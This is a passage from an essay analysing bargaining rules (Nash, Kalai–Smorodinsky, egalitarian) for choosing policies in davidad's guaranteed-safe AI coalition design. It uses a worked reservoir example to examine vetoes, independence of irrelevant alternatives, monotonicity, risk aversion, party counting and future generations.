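A veto protects the status quo as well as the parties, and the status quo may be bad. Suppose an anglers' club joins the negotiations over the reservoir. Every policy disturbs the fish slightly and leaves the club 0.1 points worse off. The club therefore vetoes every policy and lottery, and the staff keep operating the gates by hand. The farmers forgo 6 points and the town 5 to spare the club a loss of 0.1.

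The obvious fix is to let the others compensate the club. Suppose the farmers can transfer some of their utility to the club, point for point. With three equal parties, the Nash solution then gives the farmers about 4.0, the town 3.3 and the club 4.0. The club gets as much as the farmers although it has almost nothing at stake. Most of its share comes from its standing as an equal party, since it would get almost the same if the AI did not harm the fish.

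Suppose the gates are rusting, and manual operation becomes 20 points worse for the farmers and the town but stays the same for the club. The baseline falls for the two parties who need the AI, and the solver counts their escape from it as a gain to share. It picks A and has the farmers transfer about 16 points to the club, four times the club's earlier reward for consenting, although the club's own situation has not changed. A comfortable party can therefore demand more for allowing an improvement as things get worse for everyone else.

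Some holdouts would be sincere, because the parties may use different world models and each one's expected gain depends on its own forecast. A government that thinks the danger from an AI race is exaggerated will rate the status quo highly and see a safe joint project as a loss. It can then block the project because of a forecast that everyone else considers wrong, and Nash's axioms provide no way to discount that forecast.

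The designers could let the bargain impose small losses on some parties, or let a large majority override a veto. davidad's plan already leaves room for the second, since a weighted majority can change the procedure for approving a policy. A majority frustrated with the anglers could adopt a procedure that excludes them. That would end the club's veto over the reservoir, but the majority could do the same to the town. The veto therefore depends on an agreement that stops the majority from changing the procedure, and davidad's published plan does not describe one.

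## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The last premise in the case for Nash was that parties who distrust each other could agree on a few axioms in advance. They would probably accept Pareto optimality and symmetry quickly. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which separates the Nash solution from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is harder to accept.

### Nash's condition and Arrow's

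The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the same name to a different condition. His impossibility theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. One requirement is that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how each member ranks those two. Arrow's condition applies when people's preferences change but the options stay the same, while Nash's applies when the options change but the preferences stay the same.

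The Nash product violates Arrow's condition. Suppose the farmers prefer a coin toss between policies A and B to B itself, while the town prefers B. If B is worth 6 to the farmers, the product is 6 × 5 = 30 for B and 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 for the toss. If B were worth only 3 to the farmers, neither side's preference would change, but the products would be 3 × 5 = 15 and 7.5 × 2.5 = 18.75, so the collective ranking would reverse. Arrow's theorem is therefore not an objection to the Nash solution, which uses more information than rankings contain. Arguments for Arrow's condition don't support Nash's axiom either.

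Nash also stated his axiom for sets of utility numbers, whereas engineers withdraw policies. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) restated Nash's system in terms of economic outcomes. To recover the uniqueness result, he had to add the axiom that preferences over unfeasible alternatives should not matter. For the reservoir, once the specification excludes policy H, which drains the town's reserve, the farmers' opinion of H should have no effect on the gates. That seems easy to accept, but elicitors would need to take care, since people may rate B lower after an hour thinking about H.

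### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule starts from the largest gain each party could get in any outcome that leaves nobody below the baseline. For the reservoir, these gains are 12 for the farmers and 6 for the town. Together they form the *ideal point*, (12, 6), which no policy can reach. The rule selects the point where the line from the baseline to the ideal point meets the frontier.

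Along that line the farmers always get twice as much as the town. On the edge from A to B, when the farmers get *x*, the town gets 10 − 5*x*/6, so the line meets the edge where *x*/2 = 10 − 5*x*/6. There the farmers get 7.5 and the town gets 3.75, each 62.5 per cent of the best they could get. The solver would reach that point with a lottery that picks B three times in four and A otherwise. The Nash solution is B, which gives the farmers 6 and the town 5.

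### When a proof fails

Suppose the verifier cannot certify A. The Nash solution is still B. The farmers' best remaining gain is 6, the same as the town's, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to the point where both gains are equal, about (5.14, 5.14). A lottery that picks B with probability 6/7 and C otherwise gives these gains.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery had given A a one in four chance and so had to change. But it did not have to move past B, which was available throughout and gives the farmers 6. Withdrawing C is a cleaner test, since neither rule had used C. The Nash solution again stays at B. The town's best gain falls to 5, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (8, 3.33), and the town loses 0.42 points.

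| Policies available | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 and 5 | 7.5 and 3.75 |
| B and C | 6 and 5 | 5.14 and 5.14 |
| A and B | 6 and 5 | 8 and 3.33 |
| A, B, C and K, worth 0 to the farmers and 9 to the town | 6 and 5 | 6.3 and 4.7 |
| A, B, C and M, worth 18 to the farmers and 0 to the town | 9 and 3.75 | 10 and 3.33 |

The best argument for IIA in a guaranteed-safe design is that a proof can fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's merits. The bound may have been too loose, or the search for a proof may have run out of time. If next month's software found a proof, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would move the farmers from 5.14 back to 7.5, even though the dam, the weather and everyone's preferences had not changed.

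The parties would also start to care about the wrong proofs. If A fails, the town gains 1.39 points, so the town would press for a harsh audit of A and the farmers for a lenient one. Under the Nash solution neither side has a stake in whether A passes, and the audit can stay a question about safety. (Both sides still have a stake in the proof of B.)

The difference is easier to see with a method described in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, by the pseudonymous alignment researcher Diffractor. Any point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and the weights can be inferred from the outcome alone. With all three policies certified, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution implies that one unit of utility for the town counts as much as 1.2 units for the farmers. Without A, one unit for the town counts as much as 6 for the farmers, so one failed proof makes the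 town's utility count five times as much. Policy B is a corner of the frontier, so it is optimal at any rate from 1.2 to 6, and it remains optimal at all of those rates without A.

IIA allows a new policy to change the Nash solution, but only if the solver gives that policy some chance of deployment. With M on the list, for example, the solver deploys M one time in four. The rescaling in the proof of Nash's theorem shows that a new policy worth *x* to the farmers and *y* to the town leaves B in place exactly when *x*/6 + *y*/5 is at most 2. The sum is 1.8 for K, so the town would gain nothing by paying for a training run to produce it. The sum is 3 for M, and the farmers would gain 3 points from producing it.

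A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that the solution also ignores most unused policies. Treutlein describes a weaker form of IIA that it meets, in which removing unchosen options changes nothing so long as every party's best gain shrinks by the same proportion. Only the few unused certified policies that set some party's best outcome can therefore affect the result. But these are probably the most likely to fail verification, because a policy that does the most for one party tends to run close to the limits in the specification.

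Fixing the ideal point at (12, 6) in advance doesn't solve the problem either. After A is removed, the farmers would still have to get twice what the town gets, and no remaining policy or lottery except the baseline meets that condition.

### When the baseline depends on the list

All of this assumes a baseline that stays where it is, but davidad's random-dictator baseline moves when a party's favourite policy fails.

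In its limited form, that baseline was (6, 3), and the solver mixed A and B to give the farmers 7.2 and the town 4. If C then fails verification, the town's favourite becomes B, and the random dictator becomes a coin toss between A and B, which gives the farmers 9 and the town 2.5. This point is already on the frontier, so it is also the bargaining outcome.

The town has lost 1.5 points because the verifier rejected a policy that the solver was not going to use. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with manual operation as the baseline, the town lost 0.42 from the same failure. The 1.5-point loss doesn't violate Nash's axiom, because the baseline moved, but the axiom's practical benefit is gone. Anyone who wants the Nash solution because failed proofs don't affect it should not combine it with this shifting baseline.

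Designers could calculate the random dictator's value once and keep it. With the baseline fixed at (6, 3), losing C leaves the outcome at (7.2, 4). But they would have to do this before certification is complete, and a policy later found to be unsafe would still influence the bargain. A forecast of the world without the AI avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on which policies pass certification.

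### What an unused option can show

Critics of IIA object that an option can matter even if nobody takes it, because it shows what a party is giving up. With A on the list, B gives the farmers half of their best outcome. Without A, B is their best outcome, and only the town makes a concession. The farmers could reasonably say that they were generous only when A was available, and that a fair rule should take this into account.

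Alignment researchers have made the same point in terms of bargaining chips. In a real negotiation, the farmers might offer to stop asking for A if the town stops asking for C. IIA implies that removing every policy the farmers prefer to B, while keeping every policy the town prefers to B, would not change the outcome. People who think of bargaining as an exchange of concessions find this very hard to believe.

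One answer is that a bargaining chip has value only if its owner has some claim to it. The farmers never had A, and the town had no reason to agree to it. If the farmers do have a prior right to most of the water, that right belongs in the baseline, where it affects every outcome and not only those involving A. This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the choice of baseline matter even more.

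The reply specific to this design is that the list of policies is partly an accident. The figure of 12 is the best that training found and the verifier passed, so a concession measured from 12 partly reflects how much computing time went into policies for farmers. But if the limit is physical, so that the fields cannot absorb more water than A supplies, then 12 is a fact about the farms and the objection still applies.

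Some alignment researchers defend IIA on these grounds, because it makes the result depend less on how the bargaining problem was defined. Others think its value depends on what the parties want from the rule. If they want whichever arrangement is best by an agreed standard, IIA is safe, as it was for a welfare function. If they want a settlement between rival claims, the unused options are evidence about those claims, and IIA ignores it. davidad's phrase "fair Pareto improvements" suggests that he wanted the rule to settle rival claims at least to some extent, so the case for IIA in his design is mostly practical, and it is strongest when the list of certified policies is noisy.

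### A better list can leave a party worse off

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with *monotonicity*. Suppose one party's range of possible gains stays the same, but for each of those gains the most the other party can get is now at least as high as before. Monotonicity requires that the other party not end up with less.

The Nash solution can violate individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the feasible set grows in its favor. In a standard example, two parties have a baseline of (0, 0), and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). Because the set is symmetric, the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose the set grows so that its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). The first party can still get anything from 0 to 1, but for every payoff it gets above 0, the most the second party can get has risen (from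 0.75 to 0.775 when the first party gets 0.75, for example). Yet the product of the payoffs is now highest at (1, 0.7), so the Nash solution moves there and the second party drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also starts at (0.75, 0.75), but it moves to about (0.77, 0.77).

The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose engineers find policy J, which irrigates as much as A but returns the run-off to the town's intake, and is worth 12 to the farmers and 4 to the town. The farmers' range is still 0 to 12, and for any farmers' payoff above 6, the town can now get more than before. The Nash solution moves from B to J, so the town falls from 5 to 4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the farmers go from 7.5 to 9 and the town from 3.75 to 4.5.

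The Nash solution moves because J lets the farmers gain much more for each point the town gives up. Before J was available, moving from B towards the farmers took 5 points from the town for every 6 the farmers gained. With J, it takes only 1. The farmers' gain doubles while the town's falls by a fifth, and the Nash solution favors this trade because it compares percentage changes. The town might accept that reasoning in the abstract and still oppose J.

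The town might also try to delay J. If the parties have already adopted B and bargain again with B as the baseline, no policy or lottery is better than B for both sides, so the town keeps its 5 points. If J arrives before the first bargain, the town gets 4. Under IIA, the parties have no reason to care about proofs of policies that nobody will use, but the Nash solution can still give a party a reason to obstruct a better policy.

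Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition protects a party only when the other side's range is unchanged, so adding an option can also hurt someone under their solution. In the table, restoring A to a list of B and C takes the town from 5.14 to 3.75. A coalition that wanted every improvement in the list to leave nobody worse off would need the egalitarian solution, which equalises gains. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, showed for a wide class of cooperative problems that, given some weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones. If a point for the farmers counts the same as a point for the town, that solution gives each party 5.14 with A on the list, without A, and with J added. But somebody has to decide that the points count the same, which the first premise was meant to avoid.

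Every proposed rule fails some attractive condition. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* reports that independence and monotonicity are incompatible among *standard* solutions, which are those that meet Nash's other axioms. Only Nash's solution satisfies independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that both solutions conflict with expected-utility maximisation. His axioms, which include the condition that randomising should never be strictly better than choosing an action outright, lead to the sum of the parties' utilities after range normalisation. That sum violates IIA, because the scales change whenever a party's best or worst policy is added to or removed from the list.

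Rachmilevitch mentions a 1982 result by Cao that the Nash solution lies between the normalised sum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With M on the reservoir's list, for example, the normalised sum picks (6, 5), Nash picks (9, 3.75) and Kalai–Smorodinsky picks (10, 3.33). When the two outer rules nearly agree, the parties have little reason to argue over which of the three to use.

A coalition could try to choose a bargaining rule by asking which one would last. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studied which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm if its members can impose something else at a cost. The answer is Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, an equal split of money or another solution, depending on the assumptions about technology. The coalition would therefore have to know how its members could break the deal before it could use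 this approach to choose a rule.

### More than two parties

A coalition around a powerful AI would have many parties, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution already has difficulties with three. Treutlein notes this and cites Alvin Roth's work from 1979.

Suppose a fishing club joins the farmers and the town, and training produces only two policies. One is worth 1 to the farmers, 0 to the town and 1 to the club. The other is worth 0 to the farmers, 1 to the town and 1 to the club. Each party's best possible gain is 1, so the rule requires all three gains to be equal. But every lottery gives the club as much as the farmers and the town combined, so the three gains are equal only when they are all zero. The rule therefore selects the baseline, while the Nash solution is a coin toss between the two policies, which gives the farmers and the town ½ each and the club 1.

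If the solver may throw gains away, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes ½ for everyone, which wastes half of the club's gain and helps nobody. (The guarantee that each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of its best outcome also depends on this permission once there are more than two parties.)

Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) corrects the rule so that it works for more than two parties. The corrected rule makes the smallest fraction that any party gets of its best outcome as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives ½, ½ and 1 here. It is the only rule that satisfies the paper's five axioms, one of which is a form of IIA that applies only when the ideal point stays the same. Its choice can therefore still change when an extreme policy fails verification.

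Treutlein objects to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution on another ground, using an example in which three agents divide a surplus of 1 and two of them have the same goal. The solution gives the shared goal half of the surplus, as it would if only one agent held it. Treutlein thinks a goal held by two agents should get more than a goal held by one. Maximising the Nash product gives the shared goal two-thirds.

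Treutlein was writing about agents scattered across a large universe, who cannot multiply themselves to get a better deal, but members of a coalition might be able to. If the farmers registered as two cooperatives with identical preferences, the Nash solution would move from (6, 5) to (8, 3.33), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would stay at (7.5, 3.75). This seems to favour Kalai–Smorodinsky for a real institution, unless something else stops parties from splitting.

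### Reaching the Nash solution without IIA

A party who rejects IIA might still accept the Nash solution for a different reason. Lensberg proved in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) that the axiom of *multilateral stability* can replace IIA, with Pareto optimality, anonymity and scale invariance kept. Suppose all the parties agree on an outcome, and some of them then leave with their agreed gains. The others apply the same rule again to the possible outcomes that keep the departed parties' gains fixed. Stability requires that the remaining parties' gains also stay the same.

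For example, suppose the farmers, the town and the club divide 12 units of water, each party's gain is the number of units it gets, and the farmers have no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each party 4. If the club leaves with its 4, the Nash solution for the remaining 8 still gives the farmers and the town 4 each. A party that leaves with its Nash share never changes the others' shares, because once its gain is fixed, the division that maximises the product of all the gains also maximises the product of the others' gains.

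The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the test. The farmers can gain at most 6, and the town and the club at most 12 each, so it gives the farmers 2.4 and the others 4.8 each. If the club leaves with its 4.8, 7.2 units remain, and the farmers can still gain at most 6 but the town only 7.2. The solution then gives the farmers about 3.3 and the town about 3.9. The farmers therefore want the club to settle early, while the town wants it to keep bargaining.

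Treutlein finds multilateral stability very appealing, and it suits an institution whose members come and go. But it covers only cases in which some parties have finished and the possibilities stay the same, so it does not help when new policies become available between bargains, as in the earlier example with an interim policy.

With two parties, the axiom requires nothing beyond Pareto optimality, because when one leaves, the other takes the best remaining option. It constrains only rules that the parties intend to use in coalitions of different sizes.

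Stability is also less independent of IIA than it first appears. Fixing the club's gain removes every outcome in which the club gets something else, including those that show how much water the town could have had if the club had taken less. A critic who thinks unused options show what people gave up therefore has the same reason to reject stability as to reject IIA. The axiom is more likely to persuade someone who has no firm view about unused options but wants a settled share to stay the same when other parties leave.

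## Is the Nash solution fair to the parties?

davidad wrote that the Nash solution "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality". A rule that really balanced the two would sometimes accept a worse outcome for everyone in order to be fairer, and the Nash solution never does that. Its claim to fairness has to rest on which point of the frontier it picks, and on how it gets there.

### Procedure and result

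A fair procedure treats the parties alike and ignores none of them, while a fair result gives them shares they can justify to each other. A rule can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, tossing a coin between policies A and C treats the farmers and the town exactly alike but leaves one of them with nothing.

The Nash solution does well on procedural fairness, since it treats the parties alike and gives each of them something whenever possible. But the symmetry axiom alone doesn't settle the reservoir case, because the problem doesn't look the same after the parties swap places. The proof that the solution is policy B also relies on scale invariance and IIA, and neither is obviously a principle of fairness.

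If a point for the farmers counts as much as a point for the town, the utilitarian sum is highest at A, where the farmers gain 12 and the town gains 0. The egalitarian solution gives each party about 5.14. The Nash solution, B, lies between them, with gains of 6 for the farmers and 5 for the town. Compared with A, it lowers the total by 1 point and raises the town's gain from 0 to 5. Full equality would lower the total by another 0.7 points and raise the town's gain by only 0.14. This may be the balance davidad had in mind, but describing it requires a common scale, and the first premise in the case for Nash was that the parties don't have one. Without a common scale, we can describe the balance only in proportional terms, by saying that no move away from B raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

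### Strong starting positions

Suppose the farmers can afford to drill wells, which would make manual operation 2 points better for them but would go unused under A, B or C. With this new baseline, the Nash solution is a lottery that picks B five times in six and A otherwise, which is worth 7 to the farmers and 4.17 to the town. The farmers have threatened nobody, but they get more of the reservoir's water because they could pay for a better fallback.

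The philosopher John Rawls rejected "To persons according to their threat advantage" as a principle of justice, along with any division by political power, wealth or native endowments (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). He argued that advantages people hold through historical accident should not affect an agreement on the principles that regulate society's basic structure. Amartya Sen made a related complaint about Nash's theory in 1970. He argued that workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages because they would starve without a contract, and that a settlement that splits the gains symmetrically can still exploit them.

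Both complaints are about measuring gains from the no-deal outcome, so they apply to other bargaining rules too. With the wells in place, the egalitarian solution gives the farmers 6.55 and the town 4.55, and the town also loses under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Anyone persuaded by Rawls has a reason to reject the baseline, or bargaining itself, but not to replace the Nash solution with either of these solutions.

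Rawls was also writing about the basic structure of society. He might not object to two water users in a reasonably just country settling a dispute by bargaining. But a policy that governs a coalition's most powerful AI for decades is much closer to a basic structure, so his objection applies most strongly to the use that davidad cared about most.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier defended bargaining from unequal positions. He argued that people have a reason to keep an agreement only if it leaves them better off than they would be without it, and that a bargain that ignores what talented or hard-working people could do alone gives them no such reason. But he excluded any bargaining advantage gained by making others worse off. By that test, the farmers may keep the benefit of their wells, if the wells take nobody else's water, but not the benefit of diverting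 the river. Binmore was more permissive and argued that a social contract has to start from the status quo, because no outside power exists to enforce anything else.

These arguments explain why a strong party would sign and comply. They don't show that the weak party was treated fairly, and Sen's workers would comply too. A designer who accepts both points could write a safety specification that guarantees every household a daily supply, for instance, and let the solver bargain only over what is left. Someone would have to choose the guaranteed amount, but people who disagree about fair shares can often agree on what a household needs.

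### What caution costs

Two parties are dividing one unit of water. One is risk-neutral, so its utility is its share, *x*. The other's utility is the square root of its share, so it would accept a quarter of a unit for certain in place of an even chance of everything or nothing. The Nash product, *x*√(1 − *x*), is largest at *x* = 2/3, so the cautious party gets a third.

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it as follows. If one party becomes more averse to every risk, its opponent does better under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In the example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the cautious party 0.38, still well short of half.

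It is strange that the more cautious party gets less, because the final division involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, discuss Roth's explanation that each side is unsure what the other will do and fears that the talks will fail. They object that the probabilities in this story appear nowhere in Nash's model. The explanation is weaker still for davidad's design, in which a program computes the bargain, because the cautious party would get less because of a danger that the design has removed.

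Volij and Winter trace the penalty to expected utility theory, which uses a single curve to express both how much a party values extra water and how much it dislikes gambling. They replace it with a theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which people value money in proportion to its amount and show their caution in how they weigh probabilities. Two cautious parties who maximise the Nash product of these utilities split the unit equally, however cautious either one is. If both like gambling, a party that comes to like it more gets less. So the penalty depends on the utility functions as well as on the product, and elicitors could in principle avoid it by using different questions and a different theory of choice. But the rest of davidad's design assumes expected utility.

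Rausser and Simon also find that the Nash solution penalises a particular kind of caution, the fear of having no deal. The solution depends on how fast each party's utility grows, in percentage terms, as its share grows. At the solution above, 1 per cent more water raises the neutral party's utility by 1 per cent and the cautious party's by only half a per cent. A party can be more cautious than another about every gamble except those that might end in a breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still get the better deal.

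Sen's workers have that fear. Suppose an employer who is neutral about risk and a worker can earn £100 together, and the worker's utility is the logarithm of all the money she has. The Nash solution gives her about £45 if she has £100 in savings, but about £23 if she has £1.

Bargaining in instalments reduces the effect. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* studies a procedure in which the parties settle a sum over several rounds, each starting from the result of the previous one, and finds that the more cautious party still gets no more than half. In the square-root example, two equal rounds raise the cautious party's share from 0.33 to 0.39. Many tiny rounds bring it close to a half, because almost everyone is risk-neutral about tiny stakes. However, an AI's policy is harder to divide into instalments than a sum of money.

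Risk aversion usually lowers a party's share under the Nash solution, but it can raise that share when the agreement is itself dangerous. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement would. A cautious party then needs better terms before it will sign. For example, the town owns one unit of water, and an AI would deliver another for the town and the farmers to divide. Any agreement carries a one in five chance of a failure that destroys both units. The farmers are neutral about risk and have nothing else to lose. A risk-neutral town would get 0.625 of the new unit, while a town whose utility is the square root of the water it holds would get 0.78. Without the risk of failure, the risk-neutral town would get 0.5 and the cautious town 0.48.

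Deploying a powerful AI is more like this example than like dividing a sum of money, so the reversal is some comfort to cautious governments. But extra water does not make the failure less likely. The specification is meant to rule out such failures, and the better it does so, the more the original penalty on caution returns when the parties divide what is left.

The 2024 funding call from Dalrymple's programme suggests a way to take the worst risks out of the bargain. It asked for methods of eliciting *societal risk curves*, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to set out how often accidents with a given death toll may happen. If the specification contained such a curve, a cautious party would not have to give up part of its share to be safe from disasters, but it would still be at a disadvantage in bargaining over ordinary good and bad years.

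### Counting the parties

Registering the farmers as two cooperatives moved the Nash solution from (6, 5) to (8, 3.33), because the farmers' gain then counts twice in the product. Treating every farm and every resident as a separate party, each with its group's utility function, gives very different results.

| Registered parties | Each farmer's gain | Each resident's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The farmers and the town | 6 | 5 |
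| Two farm cooperatives and the town | 8 | 3.33 |
| Twelve farms and the town | 11.08 | 0.77 |
| Twelve farms and 40,000 residents | 0.01 | 6.00 |

Merging has the opposite effect. If three parties would divide a cake equally but two of them bargain as one, the pair gets half, so each of its members gets a quarter instead of a third. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, generalise the Nash solution to groups and find that forming a coalition never benefits its members in *pure* bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, though it can in other settings. If every seat counted equally, a federation bargaining as one party would do worse than its states bargaining separately, so every party would have a reason to split up.

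The gain from splitting into several parties is not always a fault. Suppose any *k* of the *n* parties could choose the policy with probability *k*/*n*, with no deal otherwise, provided they push nobody else below the baseline. Those *k* parties cannot all do better this way than under the Nash solution. Each would need the chosen policy to give it more than *n*/*k* times its Nash gain, so the ratios of their gains to their Nash gains would add up to more than *n*, which the proof of Nash's theorem rules out. For two cooperatives out of three parties, a two-thirds chance of A is worth 8, exactly what the Nash solution gives them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 7.5, so they could complain that a majority was getting less than its due. The answer of 8 is defensible if the cooperatives really are separate groups of people, but not if they are one group using two names.

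Weighted Nash products, in which each party's gain is raised to the power of its weight, separate the two cases. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed them in 1972, as Anbarci and Sun recount. Kalai's *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (1977) connected the weights with copies of a party. In the example, giving the farmers a weight of 2 has the same effect as having two cooperatives. If the two cooperatives share a weight of 1, the result goes back to (6, 5), and splitting gains them nothing. Weights also set the minimum each party can count on. If they add up to 1, a party with a weight of one fifth gets at least a fifth of the most it could gain without pushing another below the baseline.

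Somebody then has to set the weights, and the axioms other than symmetry don't determine them. Weights by population give the farmers almost nothing, and equal weights make a dozen farms count for as much as 40,000 people. The weights could also depend on what each side has at stake, what it contributes, or how much trouble it could cause, though the last brings back Rawls's complaint. The parties may not need exact weights. In the reservoir example, the Nash solution stays at the corner B as long as the town's weight is between one and five times the farmers'. But other problems have no such corner, and in those any small change in the weights moves the solution.

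davidad's plan needs weights in any case, because a weighted majority of stakeholders approves each policy, and the plan does not say where they come from. According to the roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published, he wanted to have worked out the bargaining mechanism before AI companies committed to the project in late 2024 or 2025. He described it as "a bit like the S-process", a procedure that a philanthropic fund uses to allocate grants by combining its advisers' valuations. The comparison leaves the hard part open. Donors can decide for themselves whose advice to follow, but a coalition of rivals has no donor.

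### People without a seat

The Nash product contains only the parties' gains. Suppose an irrigation policy slowly salts the soil and ruins it in sixty years. If the present farmers and the present town both like the policy, the damage to later generations does not lower the product.

Kolly and Segerie counted future people among the possible stakeholders and asked how anyone would represent them. When davidad suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives, he called them "high-bargaining-power stakeholders", which implies that other people would have less power. Conitzer and colleagues separate the question of who should give input from the question of how to combine it, and a bargaining rule addresses only the second.

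Both of davidad's suggestions improve on letting the AI's owners decide. Elected representatives answer to voters, but only to living voters in their own country. An assembly chosen by lot would include people who hold no office and have no lobby. But the solver still needs utility functions. Either the assembly agrees on one, which means settling most of the disagreement before the solver runs, or each member becomes a party, which brings back the earlier problems of counting. ARIA's call treated collective deliberation and quantitative bargaining as separate open problems and did not specify how the output of one becomes the input of the other.

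A trustee could bargain for people who are absent, such as the town's future residents. Suppose the trustee values A at 1, B at 2 and C at 4, because a full reservoir now means healthier wetlands later. With three equal parties, the Nash solution becomes a lottery that mostly picks B and sometimes C. The farmers get 5.4, the town 5.1 and the trustee 2.2. Adding the trustee leaves the farmers worse off and the town slightly better off, because the trustee wants much the same as the town. Both sides would therefore fight over who the trustee should be. Nobody can ask future residents whether the trustee's numbers are right, and weighting them by their likely population would let their interests overwhelm those of everyone alive now.

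The specification would protect people without a seat to some extent, because davidad wanted it to keep the AI from breaking through the boundaries of living things, including people. He thought such a specification could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, since cancer develops inside the boundary and a cure would have to cross it. But people without a seat would have no claim on the benefits, which would be a large loss if the AI produces great wealth. His time limit on the top-level policy would let later generations choose again, but it would not restore soil that the first policy had ruined.

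### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution seems an obvious remedy for the Nash solution's tendency to favour stronger and less risk-averse parties, but it requires comparing utility between parties. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Kalai, 1977) studies the wider family of solutions in which the parties' gains stand in a fixed ratio.

Whether the gains are equal depends entirely on how the parties' points are compared. If one point for the town is worth *w* points for the farmers, as before, the gains are equal when the farmers get *w* times as many points as the town.

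| Value of *w* | Farmers' gain | Town's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 5.54 |
| 1 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10.71 | 1.07 |

The Nash solution (third row) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (fourth row) each equalise gains at an exchange rate derived from the list of options. The egalitarian solution uses a rate based on a moral judgement. This is better if the judgement is sound, but the parties would have to agree on it first.

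Equal gains would not satisfy Rawls or Sen either, because a worker who gains as much as the employer is still poor. Strict equality is also wasteful when one party has little to gain. Suppose a rowing club joins the bargain and every policy is worth 0.1 to it. Everyone must then get 0.1, and the solver has to throw the rest away. Correcting the rule as Imai corrected the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the farmers and the town their 5.14 again. The Nash solution needs no correction here, because the club gets 0.1 under every policy and so doesn't affect the choice.

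### Results about dividing goods

Some of the Nash product's reputation for fairness comes from research on dividing goods, such as an inheritance. The best-known result, by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues in 2016, applies when items can't be split and each person values a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values. If it is possible to give everyone something they value, the division with the largest product of utilities is Pareto-optimal and *envy-free up to one good*. The second property means that if one person prefers another's set to their own, removing some single item from that set ends the envy.

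For the proof, suppose Ann would still envy Ben after the removal of any one of his items. Now let Ben give her, out of his items that she values, the one with the lowest ratio of his value to hers. Let *a*, *b* and *g* be Ann's values for her own original set, Ben's original set and the item. Her utility grows by a factor of (*a* + *g*)/*a*. Ben's shrinks by a factor no smaller than (*b* − *g*)/*b*, because the item's share of his set's value is no larger for him than for her. Since Ann would envy Ben even without the item, *b* is larger than *a* + *g*, so the product of the two factors is more than 1. The original division therefore did not have the largest product of utilities.

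An AI's policy differs from an inheritance in ways that matter to this proof. The farmers and the town live under the same policy, and the solver has no items to transfer between them, so envy-freeness has no clear meaning at the reservoir. Rawls's complaint doesn't apply to the inheritance, because the heirs start from nothing and can't improve their shares in advance by something like drilling a well. Only the guarantees of a minimum share for each party and protection for groups still hold for the AI's policy, because both follow from the shape of the feasible set and the baseline, whatever the options are.

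## Computing and certifying a Nash policy

The reservoir's Nash solution took only a few lines of algebra because training had produced a handful of policies. A real solver would have to search far more policies, and in a guaranteed-safe design a simple program should also be able to check its answer.

### When the problem is easy

Suppose the verifier has passed a fixed list of policies and the parties accept lotteries. The solver must then find a probability for each policy. A party's expected gain is the probability-weighted average of its gains from the policies, so the sum of the logarithms of the parties' expected gains is a concave function of the probabilities. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and standard software finds it quickly even with thousands of policies. An optimal lottery never needs more policies than there are parties, which is why two have been enough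 for the farmers and the town.

But the best policy may not be on the list. If the world model is small enough to write out in full, the solver can search every policy at once. Such a model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the reservoir is in some state, such as a water level and a type of weather. The controller takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each party receives a reward at every step, and its utility is the sum of these rewards.

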